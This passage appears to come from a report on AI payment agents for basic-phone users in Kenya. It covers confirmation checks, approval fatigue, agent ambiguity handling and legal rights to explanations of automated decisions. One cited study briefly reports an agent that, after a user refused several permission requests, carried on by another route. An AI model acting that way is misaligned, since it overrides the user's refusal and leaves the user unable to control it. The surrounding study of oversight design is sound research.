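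Hakikisha suits mistyped numbers, the mistake it was built to catch, because a wrong digit will probably lead to a stranger with a different name. It can also catch some AI errors. *Safaricom AI Pay Lets M-PESA Users Scan Receipts to Pay* (Ngugi, 2026) describes how M-PESA's AI Pay fills in the payment number when a customer scans a printed or handwritten receipt. If the software reads a handwritten 1 as a 7, the name of an unrelated business should reveal the error.

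But an agent that searches for a payee by name can pick the wrong St Mary's, and the name on the screen will still be the one the mother expects. Typing the number twice wouldn't help, because she would only be copying what the agent supplied. The second entry would be an independent check only if she typed it from the school's own fees letter.

### Did the name check reduce mistakes?

When it launched Hakikisha, Safaricom (2015) reported an average of 12,000 calls a day from customers who wanted to reverse payments to the wrong recipient. By March 2025 the figure had fallen to 4,000, which both Keverenge and TechCabal credit to Hakikisha.

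M-PESA grew from 21.7 million customers to 34 million over those years, while requests per million customers fell from about 553 a day to 118, or by 79%. More customers and payments should have produced more mistakes, so the raw drop in requests understates the improvement.

Other changes could make the figure overstate the name check's effect. Customers can now ask for a reversal by SMS, so the 2025 figure leaves out those who text if it counts only phone calls, as the 2015 figure did. Keverenge describes the 2025 figure as calls, while TechCabal describes it as "requests". App users can also pick a recipient from their contacts, which avoids typing errors with or without a name check. People Daily's *Safaricom explains steps to take when wrong-money recipient declines MPESA reversal requests* (2026) reports that recipients can decline a reversal, so some customers may have stopped asking.

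Hakikisha probably prevented many mistakes, because it shows customers the recipient's name, which can reveal a mistyped number. But we can't tell how many from a company's totals on two dates ten years apart. We also can't use those totals to compare the 15-second version with the Yes or No prompt, which would be the most useful comparison for anyone designing an agent.

A survey of users looks much less encouraging. *Financial Consumer Protection Survey (FCPS) Kenya 2025*, by Blackmon, Hochhalter and colleagues (2025) for the research organisation Innovations for Poverty Action, reports interviews with 1,000 people who used mobile money or similar services. Although 89% said they had to complete an extra verification step before sending money to a new number, 80% of those who used payment services had sent money to a wrong number at least once. The interviewers approached people in markets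 in Nairobi, Mombasa and two rural counties, so the sample doesn't represent all Kenyan users.

The survey asked whether people had ever made this mistake, so a misdirected payment from 2007, when M-PESA started and eight years before Hakikisha, counts as much as one from last month. Small risks also add up. Someone who makes two payments a week for ten years makes about 1,040. If every payment carries the same independent risk, one mistake in about 650 payments is enough for 80% of such people to have made at least one. The survey would therefore still find 80% if people mistyped one number in 65 and a check caught nine of every ten errors.

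In a 2021 survey by the same organisation, 35% had sent money to a wrong number in the previous 12 months. In 2025, 10% had lost money in the previous 12 months for reasons other than fraud, unexpected fees or overcharging by cash agents, most of them by sending it to a wrong number. The first figure counts mistakes and the second counts losses, so the drop does not show that mistakes became rarer.

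The sister survey, *Financial Consumer Protection Survey (FCPS) Uganda 2025* (Blackmon, Hochhalter and colleagues, 2025), found that 81% met an extra step and 27% had ever sent money to a wrong number. By the same arithmetic as above, the whole gap between the countries could arise if each Kenyan had made about five times as many payments as each Ugandan, with the same risk each time, so it doesn't show that Uganda's checks work three times as well. The surveys don't establish that Kenyans made that many more payments. The two countries also have different operators with different menus, and the Ugandan sample is no more representative than the Kenyan one. Neither survey measured how often payments go wrong with and without a check, which would be needed to judge whether the checks work.

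### Approving out of habit

Someone who sees the same request every day and always finds it correct has little reason to keep reading it. *Options, Not Clicks* (2026) asked 16 users of AI agents how they dealt with permission requests. Three said they read them carefully, and 13 said they chose "Always Allow" just to make the requests go away. The sample was small and recruited through departmental mailing lists and LinkedIn, and people who admit to not reading requests may still notice something odd.

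*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of agents damaging people's files. Weaknesses in user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had let the agent proceed without asking, often to avoid answering hundreds of requests in a session. In 31, the user did get a request, but it showed only the command, not its effect on the files. (A few reports involved both.) Reports of damage can't show how often approval works, but these show two ways it fails, and closer attention from users would fix only the first.

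The second failure occurs in the Kisumu example if the request leaves out the town. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) makes the general point that a person may need information from outside an action to judge it. It also cites research on an older problem, which is that people accept consent boxes by reflex when the boxes look like familiar boilerplate.

*Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, warns that a long run of approvals may reflect habit, fatigue or a need to get on with the work rather than growing trust. Refusals can also leave users unsure. After one interviewee refused several requests, the agent carried on by another route, and the interviewee could no longer tell whether it was respecting the limit. If the mother answers NO to a payment, she needs to know whether the agent has dropped it or is about to try another school.

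These studies concern people at computers, mostly programmers, who may get more requests in an afternoon than a parent gets about school fees in ten years. The number of requests should be less of a problem for the mother. But she approves all her other M-PESA payments on a similar screen, and if the agent's request looks the same, she may well treat it the same way.

One alternative is to ask less often. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026) reviewed five commercial agents and found that users often had to choose between repeated requests and an automatic AI reviewer over which they had little or no control. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) examines a third option, in which users write standing rules. The rule "Pay fees only to accounts I have paid before. Ask about others." takes 63 characters, so it would fit even in an 80-character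 USSD reply. Like any permission given in advance, it can become outdated. If the child moves to a new school, the old school's account still counts as approved.

### Asking only when there is a choice

Peng, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Morae*, tried to make an agent stop only where the user had a real choice to make. They began by having four blind or low-vision people use an ordinary browser agent, TaxyAI, for a week. Of the 484 tasks the agent reported as complete, annotators judged that it had done 189 correctly. It had simply failed at 113, and the other 182 went wrong because the request left something open. In 107 of these, the user hadn't given a necessary detail, such as a travel date. In the other 75, several options fitted the request and the agent picked one.

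Those 75 are the closest match in the research to the St Mary's mistake. When asked for the cheapest sparkling water, for example, the agent chose one of several at the same price without mentioning the others. Follow-up interviews showed that in 95% of the cases where the agent acted without asking, participants had never realised there was a choice.

Morae, the agent they built in response, checks for ambiguity at each step. Its model generates questions about the task, such as whether several options match or a detail is missing, and answers them from the user's request, the page and its own earlier actions. If it finds an ambiguity, it collects any information it still needs to describe the options, then pauses and asks the user. Otherwise it carries on.

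Peng and colleagues tested Morae on 256 tasks, half of which needed a pause. They compared it with simpler versions and with OpenAI's Operator, a browser agent.

| Agent | Success where a pause was needed | Success where none was needed | Share of needed pauses it made |
|---|---|---|---|
| Morae | 65.6% | 44.8% | 69.8% |
| OpenAI's Operator | 50.8% | 55.5% | 59.1% |
| An agent simply told to pause when unsure | 18.0% | 33.1% | 18.6% |

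Morae did better where the user had a choice and worse where she had none. About four in ten of its pauses were unnecessary or came too early, and it missed three in ten of the pauses it should have made. The last row suggests that adding a line to the agent's instructions may not solve the problem, at least with a model from that period (GPT-4o).

Ten other blind or low-vision people then used three of the agents on shopping, calendar and document tasks. They completed 5.5 tasks on average with Morae, 3.9 with Operator and 2.6 with TaxyAI. With Morae they also made more choices that matched their preferences, and all ten preferred it. They took longer with Morae, at 129 seconds compared with 87 for Operator and 56 for TaxyAI. The extra time over Operator matters little on a computer, but it would take up nearly a quarter of a USSD session that closes after 180 seconds.

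Morae presents its choices as buttons and form fields, which a basic phone can't show. A text message can still offer a choice in 95 characters: "3 schools match St Mary's. Which one? 1 Kisumu 2 Siaya 3 Nakuru. Reply 1, 2 or 3, or 0 to stop." The mother can't answer this with a habitual YES, as she could with "Pay St Mary's?", so she has to look at the towns to reply.

### When is a question worth asking?

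In *A2H*, Liang, Cui and colleagues (2026) propose that an agent contact a person when its confidence in the next action falls below a threshold, when the action is irreversible, or when it is stuck. They separate requests for permission, which stop the agent until the person answers, from notifications, which don't. They demonstrate the scheme on a simulated server repair but don't test it on users. Their examples of irreversible actions include transferring funds, so an agent following these rules would ask about every transfer, even 50 shillings for a neighbour, and people would probably learn to stop reading the requests.

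A better rule takes account of what each question costs and what it is likely to save. Without a question, the average loss per payment is the error rate multiplied by the loss from an error. With a question, the user catches some share of those errors, and someone bears the cost of asking. Asking is therefore worthwhile when:

error rate × share of errors caught × loss > cost of asking

Suppose the agent gets 2% of payments wrong, the user catches 60% of those errors when asked, and each question costs 5 shillings in message fees and her time. These numbers are made up for illustration. Asking is then worthwhile when the possible loss exceeds 5 ÷ (0.02 × 0.6), or about 417 shillings. For the school fees, a question saves 150 shillings on average and costs 5.

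The result depends heavily on the first two numbers, as these equally illustrative cases show.

| Situation | Error rate | Share caught | Asking pays above |
|---|---|---|---|
| The starting case | 2% | 60% | 417 shillings |
| The user mostly approves by habit | 2% | 10% | 2,500 shillings |
| The user almost always replies YES unread | 2% | 1% | 25,000 shillings |
| A school she paid last term | 0.1% | 60% | 8,333 shillings |
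| Three schools match and the agent guesses | 67% | 60% | 12.50 shillings |

Habit raises the threshold sixfold in the second case. In the third, asking costs more than it saves, even for 12,500 shillings of school fees. The last two rows show why an agent shouldn't use one error rate for everything. If it has found three schools and can't tell them apart, it should ask about almost any amount, whereas a repeat payment to a familiar account can usually go ahead. This requires the agent to detect when it is guessing, and Morae missed three in ten of those cases.

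The share of mistakes that users catch depends on the confirmation message as well as the person reading it. Someone who reads 80% of requests and recognises three out of four mistakes in them catches 60% of all mistakes. If the message leaves out the town, they catch no mistakes like the one in Kisumu.

Whether confirmation helps also depends on how often the agent asks. Imagine 100 payments, 90 of 200 shillings and 10 of 5,000. If the agent asks only about the large ones and the user catches 60% of errors, the questions save 600 shillings on average and cost 50. If it asks about all 100 and her attention drops so that she catches only 10%, the questions save 136 shillings on average and cost 500, which leaves her worse off than if the agent had asked none.

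This difficulty will remain as agents improve. As errors become rarer, the user sees more correct requests in a row and has less reason to read the next one. If the error rate fell to 0.2% and she caught 10% of errors, asking her to confirm would be worthwhile only for payments above 25,000 shillings. At that point, it makes more sense to ask only about new payees and real ambiguities than to hope that she stays alert.

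The loss in the formula can be smaller or larger than the amount paid. If half of the money sent to wrong accounts were recovered, the threshold in the starting case would double to about 833 shillings. But the mother may lose more than 12,500 shillings if her daughter misses three weeks of school. Asking can also cost more than 5 shillings, because some correct payments will be held up when the user never replies.

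### Who is confirming?

All of this assumes that the person who says yes is entitled to do so. A correct PIN shows only that whoever entered it knew it. In Blackmon and colleagues' Kenyan survey, one in three people who used a PIN or password said that someone else knew it, usually a partner or another member of the household. Sharing a PIN is often convenient for both people. But in the Ugandan survey, 4% said a spouse or household decision maker had accessed their account without permission, and 3% said one had taken out a loan in their name without permission. The agent would receive the same YES from the same phone in either case. A later section covers whether that YES legally proves consent.

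SIM cards registered in another person's name cause a related problem. In Kenya 10% of those surveyed used one, and in Uganda 36% did. A sender may therefore see an unfamiliar name even though the number is right. After several such false alarms, people learn to ignore the name, so the check won't help them when the number is wrong.

M-PESA's Shiriki Pay lets an account holder give people she trusts controlled access to spend from her wallet without sharing her PIN. Telecompaper's *Safaricom's M-Pesa shared spending tool Shiriki Pay nears 4mln users* reports over 3.7 million opt-ins. An agent that worked with such a system could treat the daughter's requests differently from the mother's. But a fraudster needs only one approval to get continuing access. Kamau (2026) reports in *How Fraudsters Are Exploiting M-PESA's Shiriki Pay Feature* that Safaricom has warned that fraudsters were persuading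 customers to add them as trusted users.

Xu and colleagues argue that a voice agent cannot establish that a speaker has permission just by recognising his voice. A smart speaker may correctly identify a twelve-year-old son, but that doesn't entitle him to spend 12,500 shillings. Voices can also be imitated, which makes recognition less reliable, and researchers have been testing detectors for fake speech since at least 2019. An agent should therefore check what each person may do separately from who they appear to be, and it should require more than a familiar voice for a large payment.

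An agent that confuses two speakers can also make an ordinary payment error. Xu and colleagues note that on a shared device, information about one person can leak into another's requests unless the designers keep each person's information separate. If an aunt tells the household's device to "pay the school again", the agent may pay her niece's school instead of her son's. If the agent first asks aloud, "Shall I pay St Mary's?", she has a chance to notice the mistake, unless both schools are called St Mary's.

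Users also need to know who is asking them to confirm. In the Kenyan survey, 70% had faced a fraud attempt in the past year, mostly by phone call or SMS, and a text asking them to approve a payment is easy to fake. If the agent asks only about payments users have just requested, and never asks for their PIN in a text, they have at least some reason to suspect an unexpected request.

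## What explanation does the law give the user a right to?

When a lender refuses a loan, or an agent pays the wrong school despite a confirmation, the user will usually want to know why. European law gives the most detailed rights to an explanation, but they wouldn't normally help a mother in Kisumu, who depends on Kenyan law. However, the Kenyan and Nigerian data protection acts use much of the same wording, so European rulings are a useful guide to what it might mean.

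### The right in the GDPR

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) is the EU's main privacy law. Its Article 22 bans decisions based solely on automated processing, such as a loan refusal that no person considered, if they have legal effects or affect someone in a similarly significant way. The ban has exceptions for decisions that are necessary for a contract, that the law authorises, or to which the person consents. In those cases, as Metikoš (2025) explains in *A Procedural Sedative*, the organisation must provide safeguards, including a right to contest the decision. (The next section covers the right to reach a human.)

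Article 15(1)(h) lets the person ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved" in such a decision, and for its significance and expected consequences. Lawyers disagreed for years about how much this entitles her to know. Radtke, in *Right to explanation*, describes the narrow reading, which relies on the same words appearing in Articles 13 and 14. Those articles cover what an organisation tells people before it has decided anything about them. On that reading, a lender could send every refused applicant the same general description of its scoring system. Radtke argues that a request under Article 15 would then add nothing, and that an organisation can easily be more specific once it has made the decision.

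### A refused phone contract for €10 a month

The dispute that settled this began when an Austrian mobile operator refused a customer a €10-a-month contract. The operator relied on an automated check by the credit assessment company Dun & Bradstreet Austria, which found her credit standing insufficient. According to *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025), her credit score was good. An Austrian court ruled that Dun & Bradstreet had broken the GDPR because it had neither given her meaningful information about the logic behind the check nor properly explained why it could not. A second court, which had to enforce that ruling, asked the Court of Justice of the European Union what the company had to tell her.

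The Court answered on 27 February 2025, in case C-203/22. According to its press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the company must describe the procedure and principles it actually applied, so that the customer can understand which of her personal data it used and how. Giving her only the algorithm would not be enough, because that explanation would be neither concise nor intelligible. It could be appropriate to tell her how far different data would have changed the result. The formal ruling, which Malta's data protection authority (IDPC) reproduces in *European Court rules that a data subject is entitled to an explanation* (2025), also requires the explanation to be "easily accessible".

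Lawyers use "counterfactual" to mean a statement of how different data would have changed the result. Radtke connects the Court's interest in counterfactuals to the odd facts of the case, in which a woman's high and possibly incorrect score led to the refusal of a contract. If Dun & Bradstreet had to say what score would have got her the contract, it would either name a figure above hers or reveal that something had gone wrong.

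The ruling also limits what a company can withhold as a trade secret. If Dun & Bradstreet believes that an explanation would reveal one, it must give the information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs both sides' interests and decides how much the customer may see. National law cannot impose a blanket ban on access in such cases. The Court of Justice left the Austrian courts to decide the dispute, and its ruling did not require the operator to give the customer a phone contract.

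The customer's claim was against the scoring company, although the operator had refused her. She could bring it because the Court had held in 2023, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, that producing a score can itself be an automated decision if a lender relies heavily on it. Someone refused by text can use this only if she knows that another company scored her, and a message such as "Credit check failed" does not identify that company.

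Austria's data protection authority, the Datenschutzbehörde (2025), wrote to the trade association for financial service providers within two weeks of the ruling to alert it to the consequences for credit scoring.

### Does the ruling make decisions easier to contest?

Metikoš thinks the explanations people get may calm them down without helping them win. The Court excluded information too technical for a layperson, such as the mathematical formula, so the company chooses what to explain, and it has an interest in not being found at fault. Some AI models are also hard to explain reliably, and different methods can produce contradictory explanations of the same model. Metikoš writes that people have a right to an explanation but "not a right to an accurate explanation". The trade secret procedure also gives companies an easy way to delay, because it sends their objections to authorities that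 are already overloaded.

A company can mislead people with true statements, even when its model is simple. Suppose a lender requires 60 points and an applicant has 52, after losing 10 for a gap in her pay and 9 for a short account history. Without the gap she would have had 62 points, and with a longer history 61, so either change would have got her the loan. If the gap was parental leave, she has a good argument against that deduction, but not against the one for her account history. A lender that tells her only that a longer history would have got her the loan gives her a true counterfactual but hides the deduction she could have disputed.

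The Court asked for more than a counterfactual. The applicant must be able to understand which of her data the lender used and how, and a reply that leaves out the pay gap would not achieve that. In its position paper *Consumers' right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), BEUC, the European federation of consumer organisations, interprets the ruling as requiring enough detail for people to use their other rights, such as the right to complain. Radtke adds that if a court needs the algorithm to assess the company's explanation, it must weigh up whether to order disclosure, perhaps only to the judge.

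Neither BEUC nor Radtke was replying to Metikoš, and neither deals with an explanation that is plausible but wrong. How serious that is depends on what the person wants to challenge. An applicant who learns that the lender recorded a four-month pay gap can check this against her own payslips without needing the formula. But if the lender's rules are themselves unfair, for example because they penalise all parental leave, one person's explanation will rarely show it. Finding that kind of unfairness requires comparing many applicants or examining the model, and excluding technical information does the most harm here. In a related piece, *Dun & Bradstreet*, Metikoš summarises the ruling as both strengthening and weakening people's ability to assess these systems. This seems right, because the ruling mostly helps people challenge errors in their own data while mostly making it harder to challenge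 errors in the model.

### Article 86 of the AI Act

The EU's AI Act contains a separate right to an explanation. The European Commission's AI Act Service Desk publishes the current text of *Article 86*, which has several conditions:

- An organisation has taken a decision about the person on the basis of an AI system's output.
- The system is on the Act's list of high-risk uses, in Annex III. Safety systems for critical infrastructure, such as water and electricity supply, are on the list, but the right doesn't cover them.
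- The decision has legal effects or affects the person in a similarly significant way.
- The person considers that it has harmed their health, safety or fundamental rights.

The person must ask the "deployer", the organisation that uses the system. Someone refused a loan, for example, would ask the lender, not the company that built its software. The lender must then explain the AI system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision.

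Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up copy of the Act, includes the list of high-risk uses. The list covers systems that assess people's creditworthiness, except those that detect financial fraud. Article 86 could therefore apply if a lender's AI refuses the mother a loan. If a payment provider's AI blocks her school fee payment because it suspects fraud, another entry on the list would have to cover the system, and none mentions payments.

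Article 86 applies only where EU law doesn't already provide the same right, so the GDPR takes priority. Radtke thinks Article 86 therefore adds little beyond an explanation of how the AI system fitted into the procedure. AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme on algorithms in society, published a similar argument that Article 86 "lingers in the shadow" of the GDPR. But a difference in wording could help the user. Article 22 of the GDPR covers decisions based *solely* on automated processing, whereas Article 86 requires only that the organisation decided on the basis of the AI system's output. If a loan officer considers an AI score and then refuses the loan, the decision may fall outside the GDPR rule but inside Article 86. The SCHUFA ruling narrows this difference for officers who simply follow the score.

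A person who gets no explanation, or a poor one, can complain to a market surveillance authority under Article 85. The authority must take the complaint into account in its work, but the article doesn't entitle her to a decision on her case. The Act's fines of up to €15 million or 3% of turnover apply to a list of duties that doesn't include Article 86, so penalties for ignoring a request depend on national rules. Many countries were also slow to set up the authorities. When the Omnibus became law in July 2026, Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* listed only five countries that had fully notified the Commission of a contact point, with three more awaiting final national decisions.

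More promisingly, a consumer organisation may be able to bring the case for people who can send only 80 characters at a time. A&O Shearman's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reports that these organisations have been able to bring collective actions under the AI Act since 27 July 2026.

### Did the Digital Omnibus delay these rights?

In November 2025 the Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to EU digital law. Its AI part became law in July 2026 and delayed most of the rules for high-risk systems. It is unclear from the summaries whether it also delayed Article 86, because that article is about high-risk systems but is not among the rules they list.

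Article 86 still applies from 2 August 2026, the Act's general start date. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), the Omnibus, moves Sections 1, 2 and 3 of Chapter III to 2 December 2027 for the systems in Annex III, but Article 86 is in Section 4 of Chapter IX, which the regulation leaves alone. A consumer manual from Austria's social affairs ministry, the Sozialministerium (2025), had given the same date for Article 86 before the Omnibus.

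Using the right before December 2027 may still be difficult. Article 6, the rule that classifies systems as high-risk, is itself delayed, so a lender could argue that its scoring system is not yet legally high-risk. The amended Article 111(2) is a bigger obstacle. For high-risk systems that were on the market or in use before the Chapter III rules start to apply, the Act covers operators, including deployers such as lenders, only if the system's design changes significantly after that date. For credit scoring, the date appears to be 2 December 2027, and every system that lenders use today predates it. Read literally, this means that no lender owes anyone an explanation under Article 86 yet, and that a lender could avoid owing one for years by keeping its old system.

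A court might well reject this reading, because it would leave a right that formally started in August 2026 with almost nobody to use it against until the end of 2027. According to the regulation's introduction, the exemption is meant to give providers time and spare them new certification for products already on sale, and neither purpose has much to do with answering a customer's question. But the word "operators" makes the reading hard to reject, and until a court rules, a refused applicant would do better to rely on the GDPR where she can.

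The other half of the Omnibus would amend the GDPR. The Commission proposed to rewrite Article 22 so that a company could rely on the contract exception even if a person could have made the decision instead. EDRi (2026), a network of European digital rights groups, objected that this would move the article away from a prohibition with limited exceptions. On 20 February 2026 the Council, which represents the member states' governments, circulated its *Presidency compromise text on Omnibus VII* (2026). An early Council draft seems to have dropped the change to Article 22, according to EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026). By June only the AI half had been agreed, and the two halves had "diverged sharply", according to Truth on the Market's *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* (2026). In mid-2026 Article 22 was still in force unchanged, though the negotiators could in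 principle still have brought the proposal back.

### The United States, Kenya and Nigeria

American law gives refused borrowers a right to reasons whether or not a machine was involved. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its Regulation B, as it stood in 2025, a lender must generally notify an applicant of a refusal within 30 days of receiving a complete application. The notice must either give the specific principal reasons or tell her that she can ask for them. The lender can't just say that she failed to reach a qualifying score. However, the official commentary on the regulation allows the lender to name a factor without explaining how or why it counted against her. For example, the lender can cite "length of residence" without adding that hers was too short.

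If the refusal relied on a credit report, the Fair Credit Reporting Act requires the lender to name the agency that supplied it and to tell the applicant that the agency didn't make the decision and can't give the reasons for it. In the EU, after the Dun & Bradstreet ruling, an agency whose score contributed to a refusal may have to explain that score. American applicants are more likely to get a reason without asking, but Europeans who ask are entitled to more detail.

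Kenya's Data Protection Act, as passed in 2019, follows the GDPR in giving people a right not to be subject to significant decisions based solely on automated processing, with similar exceptions. Section 35 adds that the organisation must notify the person in writing, as soon as reasonably practicable, that it took the decision by automated means alone. The person can then ask it to reconsider or to take a new decision that isn't solely automated, and it must tell them in writing what it did and what the outcome was. The section doesn't require the first notice to include reasons, but regulations made in 2021 partly fill this gap by requiring organisations to provide meaningful information about the logic involved.

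Section 37 of Nigeria's Data Protection Act, as passed in 2023, is closer to the European original. It has the same general right and exceptions, and the organisation must let the person obtain human intervention, express her point of view and contest the decision. The section doesn't mention an explanation. A Nigerian applicant could argue that she can't contest a decision she doesn't understand. The Court of Justice reasoned in roughly this way about the GDPR, but its ruling doesn't bind Nigerian courts.

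| Law | Decisions covered | What the person can learn | Must the organisation contact her first? |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Articles 15 and 22 | Significant and solely automated | Which of her data it used, and how | Only with general information |
| EU AI Act, Article 86 | Significant and based on a listed AI system's output | The AI's role and the main elements of the decision | No |
| US Regulation B | Credit refusals, by a person or a machine | The principal reasons | Yes, with the reasons or an offer of them |
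| Kenya, section 35 and the 2021 regulations | Significant and solely automated | That the decision was automated, and the logic involved | Yes |
| Nigeria, section 37 | Significant and solely automated | Nothing specific in the section | Not under the section |

BEUC wants guidelines that would make European organisations explain significant decisions without being asked, and promptly give reasons whenever they refuse a request. This would especially help people on basic phones, because they'd no longer have to know that the right exists, work out whom to ask and write a request.

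### A loan refused by text

The refusal text drafted earlier gives one main reason, a four-month gap in the applicant's pay, and invites her to reply WHY or call. We assume that no person took part in the decision. Here we consider only whether the content of the text is enough, since the next section covers whether a text message is an acceptable form for it.

In Kenya, the message fails because it doesn't tell her that the decision was automated. Adding " Decided by computer." would fix this, and it takes only 21 of the 43 characters left in the text. The lender must also be ready to reconsider if she replies that she was on parental leave.

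In the United States, the stated reason is more specific than the law requires. But the message gives only the main reason, and the lender must also disclose any other principal reasons. The message also omits the lender's address, a standard notice about discrimination, and the name and address of the federal agency that supervises the lender. These items take far more than 43 characters, though they don't further explain why she didn't get the loan.

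Under the GDPR, the answer to WHY matters more than the first message. In that answer, the lender must explain to her which of her data it used and how. If it used her mobile money history, her previous loans and a score from another company, it can't mention only the gap in her pay. A counterfactual such as "With no gap you would have got the loan" would be short and useful, if it's true and the lender doesn't use it to hide the other factors.

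The laws fit this case reasonably well. They differ in how much the applicant learns and whether she has to ask, but all of them are written for people who may want to challenge what an organisation has done to them.

### The misdirected school fees

The same laws are much harder to apply to the payment that went to the wrong St Mary's. American adverse-action rules don't apply, because nobody refused the mother credit. Article 86 wouldn't apply either, even if she lived in Vienna, because paying school fees isn't on the list of high-risk uses.

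The AI Act's definition of a deployer excludes people who use an AI system for personal, non-professional purposes. If a company runs the agent, the company may be the deployer. But if the user's son hosts an agent on his laptop for the family, neither of them is a deployer under the Act, and no organisation has made a decision about her. The GDPR also exempts purely personal or household activities, so her son wouldn't owe her an explanation under that law either.

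If a company runs the agent, it is debatable whether the rules on automated decisions in the GDPR and the Kenyan and Nigerian acts cover this case. The agent chose a school automatically, and the choice cost her 12,500 shillings, which many families would consider significant. The company would reply that she decided to pay and that its software only carried out her decision. If she answered YES to a confirmation request, the company could add that the process was not solely automated because a person was involved. A court might not accept that the customer's own YES counts as human involvement in the company's decision, particularly if the request left out the town. If it did, a confirmation step meant to protect her would unfortunately weaken her rights.

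Even if she won that argument, the rights are designed for a different sort of mistake. The Court of Justice requires an explanation of how a company used someone's personal data to reach a result "such as a credit profile". The agent may have held accurate data about the mother and her daughter and still matched a name to the wrong school. The remedy doesn't fit well either. Under Kenya's section 35, she could ask for a new decision that isn't solely automated. An employee would then choose the right St Mary's, but that wouldn't return the money already sent to the wrong one.

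She may get further with the ordinary right of access to personal data. All three data protection laws include it, and she doesn't have to show that there was an automated decision. Her messages to the agent are data about her, and the company's record of what it understood her to want probably is too. Under the GDPR, the company must normally answer within a month. But the right covers only what the company kept, so if the agent never recorded that it found three schools, an access request won't reveal it.

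Another possible basis is the law on managing other people's affairs. Under the German Civil Code, for example, someone who carries out a task on another person's behalf must report on its progress when asked and account for it afterwards. This duty is much closer to what the mother needs than a right designed for credit scores. It's less clear whether a company that offers a payment agent takes on this duty or only promises to supply software, and its terms of service will probably support the second view.

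### When the agent applies for the loan

A single case can also be of both kinds. Suppose the mother asks her agent to apply for a loan, and it enters her monthly income as 2,000 shillings when she had said 20,000. The lender's system refuses her, which is the correct decision given the data it received. A right to know which data it used would help her, because the explanation would show an income she doesn't recognise. She could then correct it and apply again.

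The lender cannot tell her how the figure came to be wrong. Only the company behind the agent might know that, and she has no clear right to ask. A message that gives only the main reason, such as "income too low", may not help even with the first step, because many people would believe it.

The explanation may also never reach her. If the agent made the application, the lender may send its reasons to the agent, which then has to pass them on, and this raises the problems of shortening described earlier. A lender that takes the GDPR seriously should make sure the applicant can get the explanation herself, but the Dun & Bradstreet case involved no intermediary of this kind, and the ruling doesn't cover that situation.

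### What an explanation of an action would contain

To explain an action, the company would have to tell the user how the agent interpreted her instruction, what else it could have done, and why it chose as it did. In the school fees case, the explanation might read: "You wrote: St Mary's. 3 schools matched. Agent chose Siaya (largest) without asking you."

That takes 88 characters, so it would fit in one text or on one USSD screen, with room for a number to call. European law gives people a right to a full explanation of a credit score, which might need a dozen texts. No law discussed here clearly requires the much shorter explanation of a misdirected payment.

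## Can a text message or a phone call satisfy the law?

A text message can satisfy many legal duties to inform someone in writing, and some laws accept a phone call too. Most of these laws let a company give only the main facts by text or phone, but require it to send the rest another way. The most detailed rules are European and American. They wouldn't normally cover the mother in Kisumu, but they show how lawmakers have divided information between channels.

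### Explaining a decision by text or aloud

When someone asks an organisation about an automated decision, Article 12 of the GDPR requires the answer to be "concise, transparent, intelligible and easily accessible". The organisation can answer in writing, including electronically where appropriate, or orally if the person asks for this and proves their identity. It generally can't charge for the answer.

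An SMS is electronic writing, so the lender may explain a refusal by text. But twelve linked texts aren't concise, and a single text leaves out much of what she is entitled to know. WP29, the group of EU data protection authorities that wrote guidelines on these rules in 2018, recognised the same conflict between brevity and completeness in privacy notices. It recommended giving the most important points first and keeping the full information in one place. To apply this advice to refusals, a lender could text the main reason and post a letter with the rest. A web link would be cheaper, but it isn't "easily accessible" to someone whose phone can't open it.

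Extra conditions apply to spoken explanations. WP29 treats writing as the default and automated speech as an addition. Callers should be able to replay a recorded explanation. The organisation should record the request, how it checked the caller's identity, and that it gave her the information. Her own statement of who she is isn't enough. A PIN is better evidence, but people often share PINs, so a lender that relied on one might reveal a woman's finances to her husband.

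Anyone, disabled or not, can ask for a spoken answer under the GDPR, which matters most to people who can't read. Under the article, the organisation "may" answer orally, so it isn't clear that it has to. Still, a lender that sent twelve texts to someone who had told it she couldn't read would struggle to argue that they were intelligible.

Kenya's section 35 requires written notice of an automated decision. Under the Kenya Information and Communications Act, electronic text generally counts as writing if people can still consult it later. An SMS therefore looks acceptable, but a USSD screen doesn't.

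### Selling through a medium with little room

A business that sells something at a distance in the EU must normally give the customer about twenty pieces of information first. Article 8(4) of the Consumer Rights Directive relaxes this when she orders through a medium that allows only limited space or time. The business must then put at least these facts in the medium itself:

- the main characteristics of the goods or services
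- who the seller is
- the total price
- the right to withdraw from the contract, if there is one
- how long the contract lasts and, if it has no fixed end, how to end it.

A shop's agent could just about do this in one text: "Lumo Ltd: solar lamp L2, EUR 39 incl. delivery. You can cancel by text or phone within 14 days of delivery. Form, terms: 0800 000 000. Reply BUY to order & pay." That fills all 160 characters. A phone subscription wouldn't fit, because the text would also have to give the contract's length.

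The Court of Justice considered what counts as limited space in *Walbusch Walter Busch* (2019). A German clothing company had put leaflets in newspapers and magazines, with a detachable coupon for ordering by post. The coupon mentioned a right of withdrawal, but the details were on the company's website, along with the EU's model withdrawal form, a standard form for cancelling an order. A German association against unfair commercial practices objected that the leaflet didn't include the form.

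Luzak explains in *Will the imaginary active consumers please stand up* that the Court set an objective test. A national court must consider the medium's technical features and the smallest print that an average customer in the target group could read. A company therefore can't claim it lacked space because it filled its leaflet with huge letters, but it doesn't have to buy more space. The Court gave a television advert as an example of limited time, although any company could pay for a longer one.

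When space is limited, the company must still explain the right of withdrawal in the medium itself, but it can supply the model form through a web link or a toll-free number. The Court noted that companies could no longer sell by phone if they had to deliver the form during the call.

It is unclear how the test applies to SMS. A single text plainly has limited space, but a message sent in linked parts could hold almost any sales contract. The shop can rely on Article 8(4) to leave information out if sending only one part is like buying a short advert, but not if it is like choosing a large font. The advert seems the closer comparison, because each part costs money and few customers would read twelve of them on a basic phone.

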